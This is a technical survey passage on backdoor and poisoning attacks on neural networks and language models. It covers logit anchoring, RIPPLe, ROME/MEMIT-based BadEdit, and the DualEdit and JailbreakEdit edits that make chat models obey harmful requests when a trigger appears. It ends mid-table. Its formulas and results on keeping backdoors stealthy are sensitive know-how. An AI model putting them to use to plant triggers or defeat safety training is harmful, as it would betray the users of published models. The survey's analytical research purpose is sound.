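In the text models, more than half of the changed weights belonged to the embedding of the trigger word. Changing that embedding doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary reviews, because they don't contain the word. In the image model, changing only three weights gave an attack success rate of 95.51% and a clean accuracy of 91.47%. All three were connected to the same channel of one layer, and that channel responded to the trigger. Changing only two weights lowered both scores to about 86%.

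*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) edits selected weights by hand instead of training them. The attack used 50 to 250 examples, without access to the training data. Its success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%. That bound is much looser than the results for attacks that trained 500 or 1,000 weights, but those attacks had the full training set.

### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

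The last column of the table above measures what is usually called instance-wise consistency. Zhang, Ren and colleagues introduced this measure because clean accuracy misses some changes in behaviour. They score each clean input before and after the attack and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. For a classifier, the score is whether the answer is correct, so a correlation of 1 means that the two models get the same inputs right.

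Their example of why the model should stay close to the original is a chatbot that someone trains to answer "happy new year" with the same greeting. Its average performance may not change, but it may also start wishing people a happy new year when they write "I am happy".

The correlation can be turned into a rough count of changed results. If the two models have accuracies p and q and the consistency is C, the share of inputs that both get right is

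pq + C × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10, p is 0.9387, q is 0.9272 and C is 0.572, so both models are right on about 90.6% of the images. The backdoored model newly gets about 3.3% of images wrong and newly gets about 2.1% right. Accuracy falls by only 1.15 points, but about 5.4% of the results have changed. With 500 changed weights, about 1.0% of images go from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. (These estimates treat the reported averages as if they described a single pair of models.)

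Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also trained a backdoored network from random weights on the full CIFAR-10 data. Its accuracy was 94.74%, almost the same as the clean model's 94.72%, but its consistency with the clean model was only 0.547. By the same formula, each network was right where the other was wrong on about 2.3% of the images. Two clean networks trained from different random weights would probably disagree about as much, so the disagreement is largely due to retraining rather than the backdoor.

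Whether the difference matters depends on what the user compares the model with. A model that swaps some mistakes for others is just as good for a user who checks average accuracy against a target, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues. The swaps matter to someone who built other software around the original model's specific answers, or who still has a copy of that model to compare. Consistency also doesn't measure every change, because an input that goes from one wrong label to another counts as unchanged.

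### Anchoring the outputs

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues address the problem of scarce data by penalizing changes in the model's outputs. Before a classifier computes its probabilities, it gives each class a score, called a logit. The higher a class's logit relative to the others, the higher its probability. Logit anchoring adds the squared change in every logit on the attacker's clean examples:

1/(1 + λ) × loss on clean and triggered data + λ/(1 + λ) × Σ (new logit − old logit)²

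The penalty is summed over all classes and averaged over the clean examples. With λ at 2, it has twice the weight of the ordinary loss. Unlike Garg and colleagues' term, it compares raw scores rather than predictions, so it still applies when the predicted probabilities hardly change.

This difference probably explains much of its advantage with scarce data. For a linear classifier and small changes, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues show that the clean loss on an example rises by about

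¼ × Σ pᵢpⱼ(εᵢ − εⱼ)²

where pᵢ is the original probability of class i, εᵢ is the change in its logit, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. With two classes, this becomes ½p₁p₂(ε₁ − ε₂)². If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, the factor in front of the squared difference is about 0.0005. If the probability is 60%, it is 0.12, or 240 times as large.

The attacker's few examples usually come from the original model's training data, and a model tends to be very confident on those. The ordinary clean loss therefore hardly rises when the logits change, although the same changes would flip the model's answer on less certain inputs. The anchoring penalty doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it counts the change in full. It still can't protect behaviour that none of the attacker's examples involve.

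In the main experiment, the attacker had 640 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-34 with 94.72% accuracy. Half of the training examples carried the trigger. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues compared five methods, each starting from the clean model. BadNets here means ordinary poisoning. The L2 penalty adds the squared distance between the new and old weights to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation does the same but multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of the loss's curvature for that weight on clean data. The sparse penalty adds the sum of the absolute weight changes.

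| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Attack success rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.58% | 1.14 | 97.63% | 0.697 |
| L2 penalty | 93.68% | 1.04 | 93.48% | 0.729 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93.81% | 0.91 | 95.20% | 0.739 |
| Sparse penalty | 93.89% | 0.83 | 97.67% | 0.752 |
| Logit anchoring | 94.41% | 0.31 | 97.28% | 0.859 |

Ordinary poisoning lowered main-task accuracy by 1.14 points. Anchoring avoided 0.83 points of that loss, and its attack success rate was only 0.35 points lower. The L2 penalty avoided 0.10 points and reduced the success rate by more than four, so even that small improvement may reflect a weaker backdoor. Elastic weight consolidation had a similar problem. The sparse penalty is not the strongest version of its approach, since Zhang, Ren and colleagues had found that restoring the least-changed weights works better.

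The distance between the new and old weights didn't predict how much performance on clean data suffered. The L2 penalty changed the weights the least, by a total of 0.879, compared with 1.331 for anchoring and 1.510 for ordinary poisoning. In the two-weight illustration, the change that harms clean performance the least is also longer than the shortest one, at 0.99 against 0.71.

The same experiment gave larger accuracy losses on other tasks. The text models were versions of BERT, and the attacker had only 64 sentences. The image tasks, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, have more classes than CIFAR-10, but the attacker still had 640 images. The table gives clean accuracy.

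| Task | Original | BadNets | L2 penalty | Elastic weight consolidation | Sparse penalty | Logit anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.59% | 78.91% | 80.25% | 82.98% | 83.64% | 84.85% |
| SST-2 | 92.32% | 87.61% | 88.30% | 87.27% | 88.07% | 88.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.79% | 75.90% | 75.77% | 75.18% | 76.07% | 78.30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.27% | 53.39% | 53.33% | 53.02% | 52.44% | 55.42% |

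Every method had an attack success rate above 98% on the text tasks. Ordinary poisoning lowered clean accuracy by 14.7 points on IMDB, and anchoring reduced that loss to 8.8 points, which users would probably still notice. On SST-2, anchoring reduced the loss from 4.7 points to 3.8. On CIFAR-100, it nearly eliminated the loss, but its attack success rate was 2.2 points lower than that of BadNets.

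Zhang, Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with BadNets five times, using different examples each time. On CIFAR-10, the mean accuracy was 93.88% for BadNets and 94.48% for anchoring, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.11 points. The means were 79.70% and 89.38% on IMDB, and 83.30% and 87.20% on SST-2, with standard deviations between 1 and 2.3 points. Anchoring's advantage is therefore unlikely to be chance, although its size on the text tasks varies a lot with the attacker's sentences.

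The comparison favours anchoring in one respect. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried about 20 values of λ for each method that has one, and for every run they reported the epoch with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. They kept the poisoned share at 50% for ordinary poisoning, which has no λ. Lowering that share might have recovered some accuracy without any extra term.

They also tested anchoring to a different clean model from the one under attack. With another ResNet-34 as the reference, clean accuracy was 94.52%, slightly higher than with ordinary anchoring, but consistency dropped from 0.859 to 0.742. Any good model's outputs can help to preserve accuracy, but preserving the original's particular answers requires the original's outputs. (Anchoring reappears in later work as a baseline for attacks on language models.)

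The clearest test of the two-weight argument gave the attacker all the CIFAR-10 training data and the same clean starting model. With this much clean data, ordinary poisoning did not measurably reduce clean accuracy, which was 94.79% against the original model's 94.72%. The penalties on weights lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points, to 94.22% with the L2 penalty, 94.25% with elastic weight consolidation and 94.39% with the sparse penalty. Anchoring reached 94.93%, but its 0.14-point lead over ordinary poisoning is within the variation between runs. It did improve consistency, from 0.739 to 0.822. Attack success rates were between 98.2% and 99.4%.

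This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang, Ren and colleagues, where ordinary poisoning lowered accuracy by 1.15 points on the same images, also with the full data. The difference may come from the training setup, since Zhang, Ren and colleagues used a smaller network and a step size of 0.01, ten times larger than that of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues. Larger steps can move a model further from a good solution, while the two-weight argument assumes that training reaches the minimum. If so, gentler training would also have avoided part of the accuracy loss that sparse changes prevented.

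### Poisoning a model that someone else will fine-tune

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) consider an attacker who publishes a language model that a victim then fine-tunes for a particular task. The attacker wants the backdoor to work after fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model to perform as well as an unpoisoned one. The attacker may have plenty of clean data, but only from a similar task and not from the victim's own dataset.

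The exact objective is to minimize the backdoor loss of the model that results from fine-tuning. That is hard to compute, because each candidate set of weights would need its own fine-tuning run. Kurita and colleagues approximate it by looking at one small fine-tuning step. Such a step changes the backdoor loss by about

−step size × (backdoor gradient · fine-tuning gradient)

If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, fine-tuning makes the backdoor worse. They therefore penalize negative products:

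backdoor loss + λ × max(0, −backdoor gradient · fine-tuning gradient)

The two gradients used earlier to illustrate MGDA, (0.2, 0) for the main task and (−0.6, 0.8) for the backdoor, have a dot product of −0.12. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 would raise the backdoor loss by 0.012, and the penalty would be 0.12λ. MGDA would reweight the two gradients at the same point, whereas this penalty moves the model to weights where they conflict less. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's data computes the fine-tuning gradient on the substitute dataset.

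Kurita and colleagues call the method RIPPLe. It has no separate term for clean accuracy, though half of the examples in its backdoor loss are clean. Its penalty directly protects the backdoor and can help clean performance only by reducing the conflict between the two tasks.

The next table compares RIPPLe with ordinary poisoning of BERT after the victim's fine-tuning. Each cell gives the clean score, then the attack success rate. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxic comments and spam. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and averages performance over the classes, so it is lower when a model does poorly on one class.

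| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned score | Ordinary poisoning | RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Same as victim's | 92.9 | 91.5, 100% | 93.1, 100% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | IMDb | 92.9 | 83.1, 14.5% | 92.7, 99.8% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Yelp | 92.9 | 90.8, 100% | 92.4, 100% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Amazon | 92.9 | 91.4, 100% | 92.2, 100% |
| Toxic comments | Same as victim's | 80.2 | 78.3, 99.2% | 79.3, 100% |
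| Toxic comments | Jigsaw | 80.2 | 81.2, 74.2% | 79.4, 80.4% |
| Toxic comments | Twitter | 80.2 | 77.3, 79.5% | 79.7, 87.1% |
| Spam | Same as victim's | 99.0 | 41.0, 97.1% | 98.8, 0.4% |
| Spam | Lingspam | 99.0 | 41.0, 97.3% | 68.1, 24.5% |

On sentiment classification, RIPPLe's accuracy advantage over ordinary poisoning was largest when the attacker used IMDb reviews, at 9.6 points. Its backdoor was also far more successful, so the higher accuracy didn't come from a weaker attack. The gap was even larger, at 13.2 points, when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, although both backdoors were then much less reliable. The gap was 1.6 points with Yelp reviews and 0.8 with Amazon reviews. Some substitute datasets are evidently much worse than others, and the attacker can't easily tell which without the victim's data.

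Kurita and colleagues write that RIPPLe preserves clean performance better than ordinary poisoning on all the tasks. In their figures, however, ordinary poisoning had 1.8 points higher clean performance in the attack on toxic comments with Jigsaw data. Its attack success was also 6.2 points lower, so the two attacks weren't equally strong.

The spam results are the least informative in the table, although they show the largest apparent gains in clean performance. Ordinary poisoning scored 41.0. A model that called every email legitimate would also score below 50 and would pass every triggered spam email, so ordinary poisoning's 97% success rate may not reflect a backdoor. With the victim's own data, RIPPLe scored 98.8 because it had not planted a backdoor; its success rate was 0.4%, the same as the unpoisoned model's. A version that also gave the trigger words an embedding typical of legitimate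 email kept the score of 98.8 and succeeded on 57.8% of the triggered spam. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is difficult to attack because its usual signs, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, are so strong.

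## Writing a backdoor into a language model by editing its weights (2022–2024)

Kurita and colleagues, like nearly all earlier attackers, planted their backdoors by training. In 2022, researchers who wanted to correct outdated facts in language models developed an alternative that uses a formula to calculate changes to a few weight matrices. This approach, called locate-and-edit, first finds the part of the network that supplies a fact and then changes that part. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to plant backdoors and reported almost no loss of clean performance. The formula includes a clean term carried over from fact editing.

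### Finding where a model recalls a fact

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final list.

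Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated which of these steps supply facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to about 8.5% when they added random noise to the name of the subject (here, "Space Needle"). They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its value from the normal run. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state carries information about the fact.

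Apart from states just before the prediction, the most effective states to restore were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring one of these recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name. Locating a fact this way may not reliably show where an edit will work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared several editing methods across layers, and its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between localization and editing.

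### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward step multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate list is typically four times as long as the original (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this step as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the text and the second holds the information associated with each pattern.

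Meng, Bau and colleagues adopted a version of this idea. They call the intermediate list the key, k. If W is the second matrix, the layer's output is Wk, which they call the value. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value for one key, k\*, to a new value, v\*, and disturbs the rest as little as possible. Suppose that the columns of K are the keys that occur in ordinary text and the columns of V are the values that go with them. ROME adds a matrix Δ to W by solving

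minimize ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² subject to (W + Δ)k\* = v\*

The constraint inserts the new fact, and the squared error is the clean term. Meng, Bau and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old keys and values. The cross terms then cancel, and the edit raises the error by exactly ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text. Even if W is not the best fit, ‖ΔK‖² still measures this change, so the formula keeps the edited layer close to the original.

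The editor needs neither K nor V to compute this, only the matrix C = KKᵀ. This matrix, an uncentred covariance, records how strongly each pair of numbers in the key tends to be active together. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The solution is

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose keys have only two numbers and the layer has a single output. In ordinary text the first number is often large and the second is usually small, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new fact has the key k\* = (1, 1), and its output must rise by 1. C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 1.01, so Δ is (0.01, 1)/1.01, or about (0.010, 0.990). Almost all of the change is in the weight that ordinary text hardly uses. The split matches the earlier two-weight illustration because C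 plays the role of the curvature of the clean loss.

ROME therefore penalizes changes in clean outputs, as logit anchoring does, but it applies the penalty inside one layer and solves the problem exactly, without a training run. The penalty is averaged over Wikipedia text, so inputs whose keys are rare there add little to C, and the formula does little to preserve the layer's output on them.

ROME also has to find v\*, which it does by gradient descent on the value while keeping the weights fixed. It searches for an output that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after the words "[subject] is a". For example, if an edit makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should still describe it as a tower.

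### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT, which also spreads each edit over several layers. Within a layer, MEMIT replaces the constraint with a second squared error, where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values:

minimize ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

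The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the sample of ordinary text. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective that combines preservation with memorization. ROME memorizes the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in it to reduce disturbance elsewhere.

The editor sets that trade-off through λ, which acts like the number of ordinary examples in a training set. Raising λ is therefore like poisoning a smaller share of the training data. The table continues the example with two-number keys, where disturbance is the total squared change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text.

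| Update | Change in the weights | Change in output for the new key (target: 1) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest change, ignoring C | (0.500, 0.500) | 1.00 | 25.3 |
| ROME | (0.010, 0.990) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MEMIT, C₀ = C/10 | (0.009, 0.901) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MEMIT, C₀ = C | (0.005, 0.498) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT, C₀ = 10C | (0.001, 0.091) | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last four updates point in the same direction, which C determines, and λ sets only their size. Most of the improvement comes from choosing the direction well. In experiments with MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found the same effect of λ as in the table. As they raised λ, the model's answers about other subjects and the fluency of its text steadily improved, but more edits failed.

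### What an edited fact costs

Both groups measured side effects with CounterFact, a set of false statements to insert, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. For each edit, the neighbour score is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the true answer to the inserted one. The table also shows how often the model prefers the inserted answer on rephrased prompts.

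| Model and number of edits | Method | Success on rephrased prompts | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one | None | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one | Fine-tuning | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, one | Fine-tuning, limit on each weight | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, one | ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | None | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | Fine-tuning, penalty on large weights | 77.0% | 46.9% |
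| GPT-J, 10,000 | ROME, one fact after another | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | MEMIT | 88.6% | 73.7% |

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, a single ROME edit lowered the neighbour score by 2.7 points, and 10,000 MEMIT edits lowered it by 9.8. Fine-tuning lowered it far more, except when the limit on how much each weight could change was so tight that the edit often failed on rephrased prompts.

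The comparison is unequal because the fine-tuning baselines trained only on the new statements, while ROME and MEMIT also used a summary of 100,000 clean activations. The baselines' limit on each weight and penalty on large weights restrict the change, but neither contains information about which weights ordinary text depends on.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact, but 1.3 times less likely to judge it more fluent. Meng, Bau and colleagues infer that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their automatic measure doesn't capture. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME struggled with 100 edits and broke down beyond that, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that MEMIT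 overfits on newer models.

### A backdoor as a new entry in the store

Li and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads an open language model, edits it and publishes the result as a good general-purpose model. The attacker has 15 examples of the task they want to corrupt and no access to the model's training data. Users may apply the model to any task, so the attacker has to preserve its performance on many other tasks as well as the corrupted one.

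The argument for using a fact editor is that a backdoor resembles a fact, since both link something in the input to a particular output. The resemblance is imperfect. A fact has one subject, and ROME can represent it with one averaged key. A trigger can occur in any sentence, and the key at its position varies with the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore use several keys and values for one backdoor, taken from different sentences. If Kb and Vb hold these, the objective for one layer is

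minimize ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)Kb − Vb‖

The first term covers the knowledge already stored in the layer, and the second covers the backdoor. This objective is the same as MEMIT's, except that it omits the squares and has the trigger in place of the new facts. Li and colleagues estimate the first term as MEMIT does, from the covariance of keys in 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

That covariance may not protect the attacked task's own clean inputs. In the two-number example, if a clean film review has the key (1, 0.5), the ROME update of (0.010, 0.990) changes the output for that review by 0.505, about half as much as for the triggered key. Ordinary text seldom uses the second number, so C gives little weight to changes there, but the reviews in this task do use it.

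For this reason, Li and colleagues pair the backdoor edit with a clean edit on the same sentences, without the trigger and with correct answers. They compute the two separately and add them:

Δ = Rb Kbᵀ(C + KbKbᵀ)⁻¹ + Rc Kcᵀ(C + KcKcᵀ)⁻¹

Each R is the difference between the wanted values and the layer's current outputs, with b for backdoor and c for clean. The full method also spreads R over several layers. Adding two separate solutions differs from solving for both at once. If the layer already gave the wanted value for a clean review, Rc and the clean edit would both be zero, and the unwanted shift of 0.505 would remain. In a joint solution, that shift would count as an error.

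Two other parts of the method make up for some of this. Li and colleagues apply the edits in several rounds and calculate each one from the weights left by the previous round, so the clean edits in later rounds can correct shifts from earlier ones. They also choose the clean values to make the correct answers as likely as possible, so the clean edits teach the model a little of the task as well as preserving its behaviour. How much they help is unknown, because Li and colleagues report no version without them.

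Even if facts are easy to locate and edit, other behaviour may not be. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing work concerns facts, which leaves open whether the same patterns hold for other kinds of learning. BadEdit is one test of this, and its backdoors took hold in nearly every case. When Li and colleagues tried the edit in different layers, it was much less effective in the first and last ones, but clean accuracy on film reviews hardly changed in any of them. This suggests that the covariance and the clean edits preserve clean performance more than the choice of layer does.

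### Results on unrelated tasks

Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). They then measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages in which each question follows on from earlier ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on all 67,349 SST-2 training examples, half of them poisoned. One baseline trained all the weights, one trained only the first few layers, and one used logit anchoring.

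| Method | GPT2-XL, exact match | Clean cost | GPT-J, exact match | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.50 | – | 55.60 | – |
| BadEdit | 44.30 | 0.20 | 55.50 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, all weights | 31.60 | 12.90 | 40.20 | 15.40 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, first few layers | 37.90 | 6.60 | 41.40 | 14.20 |
| Logit anchoring | 33.40 | 11.10 | 44.10 | 11.50 |

All the methods had attack success rates above 98% on the target tasks, so the edit didn't preserve performance by planting a weaker backdoor. Li and colleagues also report that poisoned fine-tuning lowered GPT2-XL's score by 29% of its original value, or 12.9 points. BadEdit's losses of 0.1 and 0.2 points are too small to distinguish from zero, because the paper gives one figure per model and no spread over repeated edits.

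Results on zsRE, a set of factual questions, were similar. BadEdit lowered accuracy from 34.10% to 34.09% on GPT2-XL and from 38.88% to 38.57% on GPT-J. Fine-tuning all the weights on poisoned data lowered it to 27.97% and 31.37%, respectively.

### Results on the corrupted tasks

The next table shows clean accuracy on the corrupted tasks, which were classifying film reviews and sorting news stories into four topics. The models did each task with or without a few solved examples in the prompt. This time Li and colleagues gave the baselines the same 15 examples as BadEdit.

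| Model | Task | Original | BadEdit | Poisoned fine-tuning | Logit anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Reviews, bare prompt | 57.80% | 57.80% | 50.92% | 54.46% |
| GPT2-XL | Reviews, solved examples | 86.12% | 86.08% | 52.64% | 82.50% |
| GPT2-XL | News, bare prompt | 51.88% | 52.22% | 31.60% | 47.48% |
| GPT2-XL | News, solved examples | 61.23% | 60.91% | 33.60% | 57.97% |
| GPT-J | Reviews, bare prompt | 64.22% | 64.33% | 59.63% | 60.39% |
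| GPT-J | Reviews, solved examples | 92.66% | 92.55% | 49.08% | 73.05% |
| GPT-J | News, bare prompt | 61.48% | 62.53% | 30.18% | 42.27% |
| GPT-J | News, solved examples | 68.90% | 68.87% | 37.59% | 76.09% |

BadEdit lowered main-task accuracy by at most 0.32 points in these tests. GPT-J's accuracy on news stories rose by a point with the bare prompt, possibly because of the clean edits. The losses were somewhat larger on three newer models, up to 3.2% on a fact-checking task.

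The baselines in this table are very weak. Li and colleagues suspect that they overfitted the 15 examples, as one would expect when training billions of weights on so little data. The fine-tuned models also often failed to learn the backdoor. On news stories, GPT-J had an attack success rate of zero after poisoned fine-tuning, with or without solved examples. Two of the clean scores for reviews, 50.92% and 49.08%, add up to 100%, and 50.92% recurs for the baseline that trained only the first few layers, so these models probably gave every review the same answer. The bare-prompt test on reviews is also easy to pass, because the original GPT2-XL could hardly do the task, scoring 57.80% on a choice between two answers.

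Li and colleagues omit clean accuracy on these tasks for the baselines trained on all the data, because they consider the comparison unfair to BadEdit. A model trained on tens of thousands of labelled reviews would probably classify reviews better than the original model, even with a backdoor. The evidence that BadEdit better preserves clean performance at equal attack success therefore comes from the unrelated tasks.

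### The editing method or the clean data?

Editing lost 13 to 15 fewer points on CoQA than poisoned fine-tuning did, but the gap may be partly due to the clean data each method used. Half of the fine-tuning examples were clean, but these were all film reviews with one-word answers, so they did not train the model to keep answering questions about a passage. BadEdit computed its covariance from general text, which is a much better sample of what a language model has to do. This matches the difference between unrepresentative and roughly representative clean data in the two-weight example.

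Li and colleagues' own results support this reading. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 15, 150, 1,500 and 67,349 examples, the relative loss on CoQA was 24.9%, 27.1%, 26.3% and 29.0%, respectively. About 4,500 times as much data from the same task made the loss slightly worse, so the baselines needed examples from other tasks rather than more of the same. Logit anchoring had the same problem because it held the model's outputs steady only on film reviews. Its loss was 1.8 points smaller than that of poisoned fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and 3.9 points smaller on GPT-J.

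The experiment also did not include a model fine-tuned on the reviews without poisoning. Language models often lose other skills when trained on one narrow task, and the paper names this as a cause of the loss. Some of the 12.9-point loss, perhaps most, would therefore occur without a backdoor. Li and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean reviews to see whether the backdoor survived, but did not report CoQA scores for those models.

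The methods also differed in how many weights they changed. BadEdit altered about 2% of the weights in GPT2-XL, while the baseline that trained only the first few layers altered about 6%. That baseline lost 6.6 points on CoQA, about half as much as training all the weights did. On GPT-J, it lost only 1.2 points less than training all the weights, and on zsRE it scored worse. Changing fewer weights sometimes helps, but it falls far short of explaining BadEdit's results.

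Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) ran the missing control for fact editing in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning and varied the clean data. In some runs they added 20 unrelated true facts for each inserted one, so that clean facts made up about 56% of the training set. They also tried training only three of the layers that MEMIT edits. All the fine-tuned models below learned the new facts as well as MEMIT or better, to within a fraction of a point.

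| Method | Clean facts | Layers trained | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | None | All | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuning | None | Three | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 per edit | All | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 per edit | Three | 80.2% |
| MEMIT | Covariance of general text | Six | 73.7% |

Fine-tuning without clean facts trailed MEMIT by 35.7 points. Adding clean facts closed 34 points of that gap, and training only three layers closed 16 on its own. With both changes, fine-tuning beat MEMIT by 6.5 points. The comparison between all layers and three layers isn't exact, because the runs on all layers trained a small added set of weights and the runs on three layers trained the original ones.

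Training on clean facts preserved the model's other facts but not its fluency, a score that falls when a model repeats itself. Fluency was 622.4 before the edits, 619.9 after MEMIT and 352.0 after fine-tuning all layers with clean facts. When Gangadhar and Stratos added a loss on random Wikipedia passages, with a weight of 0.1, fluency recovered to 609.2. The edit score, which combines success on the new facts with the neighbour score, fell slightly, from 86.5 to 84.8.

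When the researchers inserted one fact at a time into GPT-2 XL, ROME kept part of its advantage over fine-tuning. Its neighbour score was 75.4%, compared with 40.4% for plain fine-tuning and 69.0% for fine-tuning with 15 similar facts. Adding this clean data closed most of the gap but left ROME 6.4 points ahead. BadEdit inserts one backdoor from a few examples, which is closer to this case than to 10,000 edits at once. An exact solution that uses a summary of 100,000 activations may well do better than a short training run on a handful of clean examples.

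Gangadhar and Stratos's experiments concern facts and did not test general abilities such as question answering. If backdoors behave similarly, most of BadEdit's advantage on CoQA comes from its clean data, and fine-tuning on poisoned data mixed with some general text would have lost far less than 12.9 points. Li and colleagues did not run that baseline.

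## Side effects of weight edits on newer language models (2024–2026)

Li and colleagues measured BadEdit's near-zero performance losses mostly on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were weak at several of the tasks tested. Later attackers have edited chat models that score much higher on standard benchmarks and so have more performance to lose. The losses on these models are larger, though usually still modest, and some don't show up on standard benchmarks.

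### Later attacks that reuse fact editing

*MEGen* (2024) proposes a single editing method for planting backdoors in both classification and free text generation, and tests it on models including Llama2-7b-chat. JailbreakEdit and DualEdit instead aim to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) computes its edit with ROME's formula, including the clean term, and tests three chat models on seven benchmarks before and after the edit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

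| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 54.13 → 53.89 | 72.95 → 71.81 | 76.47 → 73.45 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.35 → 88.41 | 90.94 → 86.47 | 84.29 → 85.44 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 52.20 → 51.83 | 72.90 → 66.90 | 72.87 → 69.77 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 78.33 → 78.36 | 83.76 → 83.23 | 85.53 → 83.23 |
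| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.39 → 22.44 | 74.37 → 73.01 | 84.76 → 80.09 |
| Science questions, easier (ARC-E) | 74.53 → 74.49 | 93.35 → 92.97 | 96.88 → 95.24 |
| Science questions, harder (ARC-C) | 58.02 → 57.67 | 83.19 → 83.62 | 90.67 → 83.53 |
| Average | 60.56 → 61.01 | 81.64 → 79.72 | 84.50 → 81.54 |

Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy drop below 1.48%, which they call minimal. That figure averages a gain of 0.45 points on the oldest model, Llama-2-7B, with losses of 1.92 and 2.96 points on the two newer ones. The newer models each lost accuracy on six of the seven benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.14 points on the harder science questions. Part of the difference may be that Llama-2-7B had less accuracy to lose. On QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, it scored 52.20% and the edit hardly changed that, while the newer models scored about 73% and lost 6.00 and 3.10 points.

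Jiang and colleagues also write that the loss is substantially smaller than in backdoor attacks that use fine-tuning, but they tested no fine-tuned model on these benchmarks. They report neither scores for the other editing attacks nor how much scores vary across repeated edits.

They do report one measure of clean behaviour for all the attacks, the share of harmful requests the model complies with when the trigger is absent. The next table gives that share for one of their three sets of harmful requests.

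| Model | Unedited | BadEdit | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
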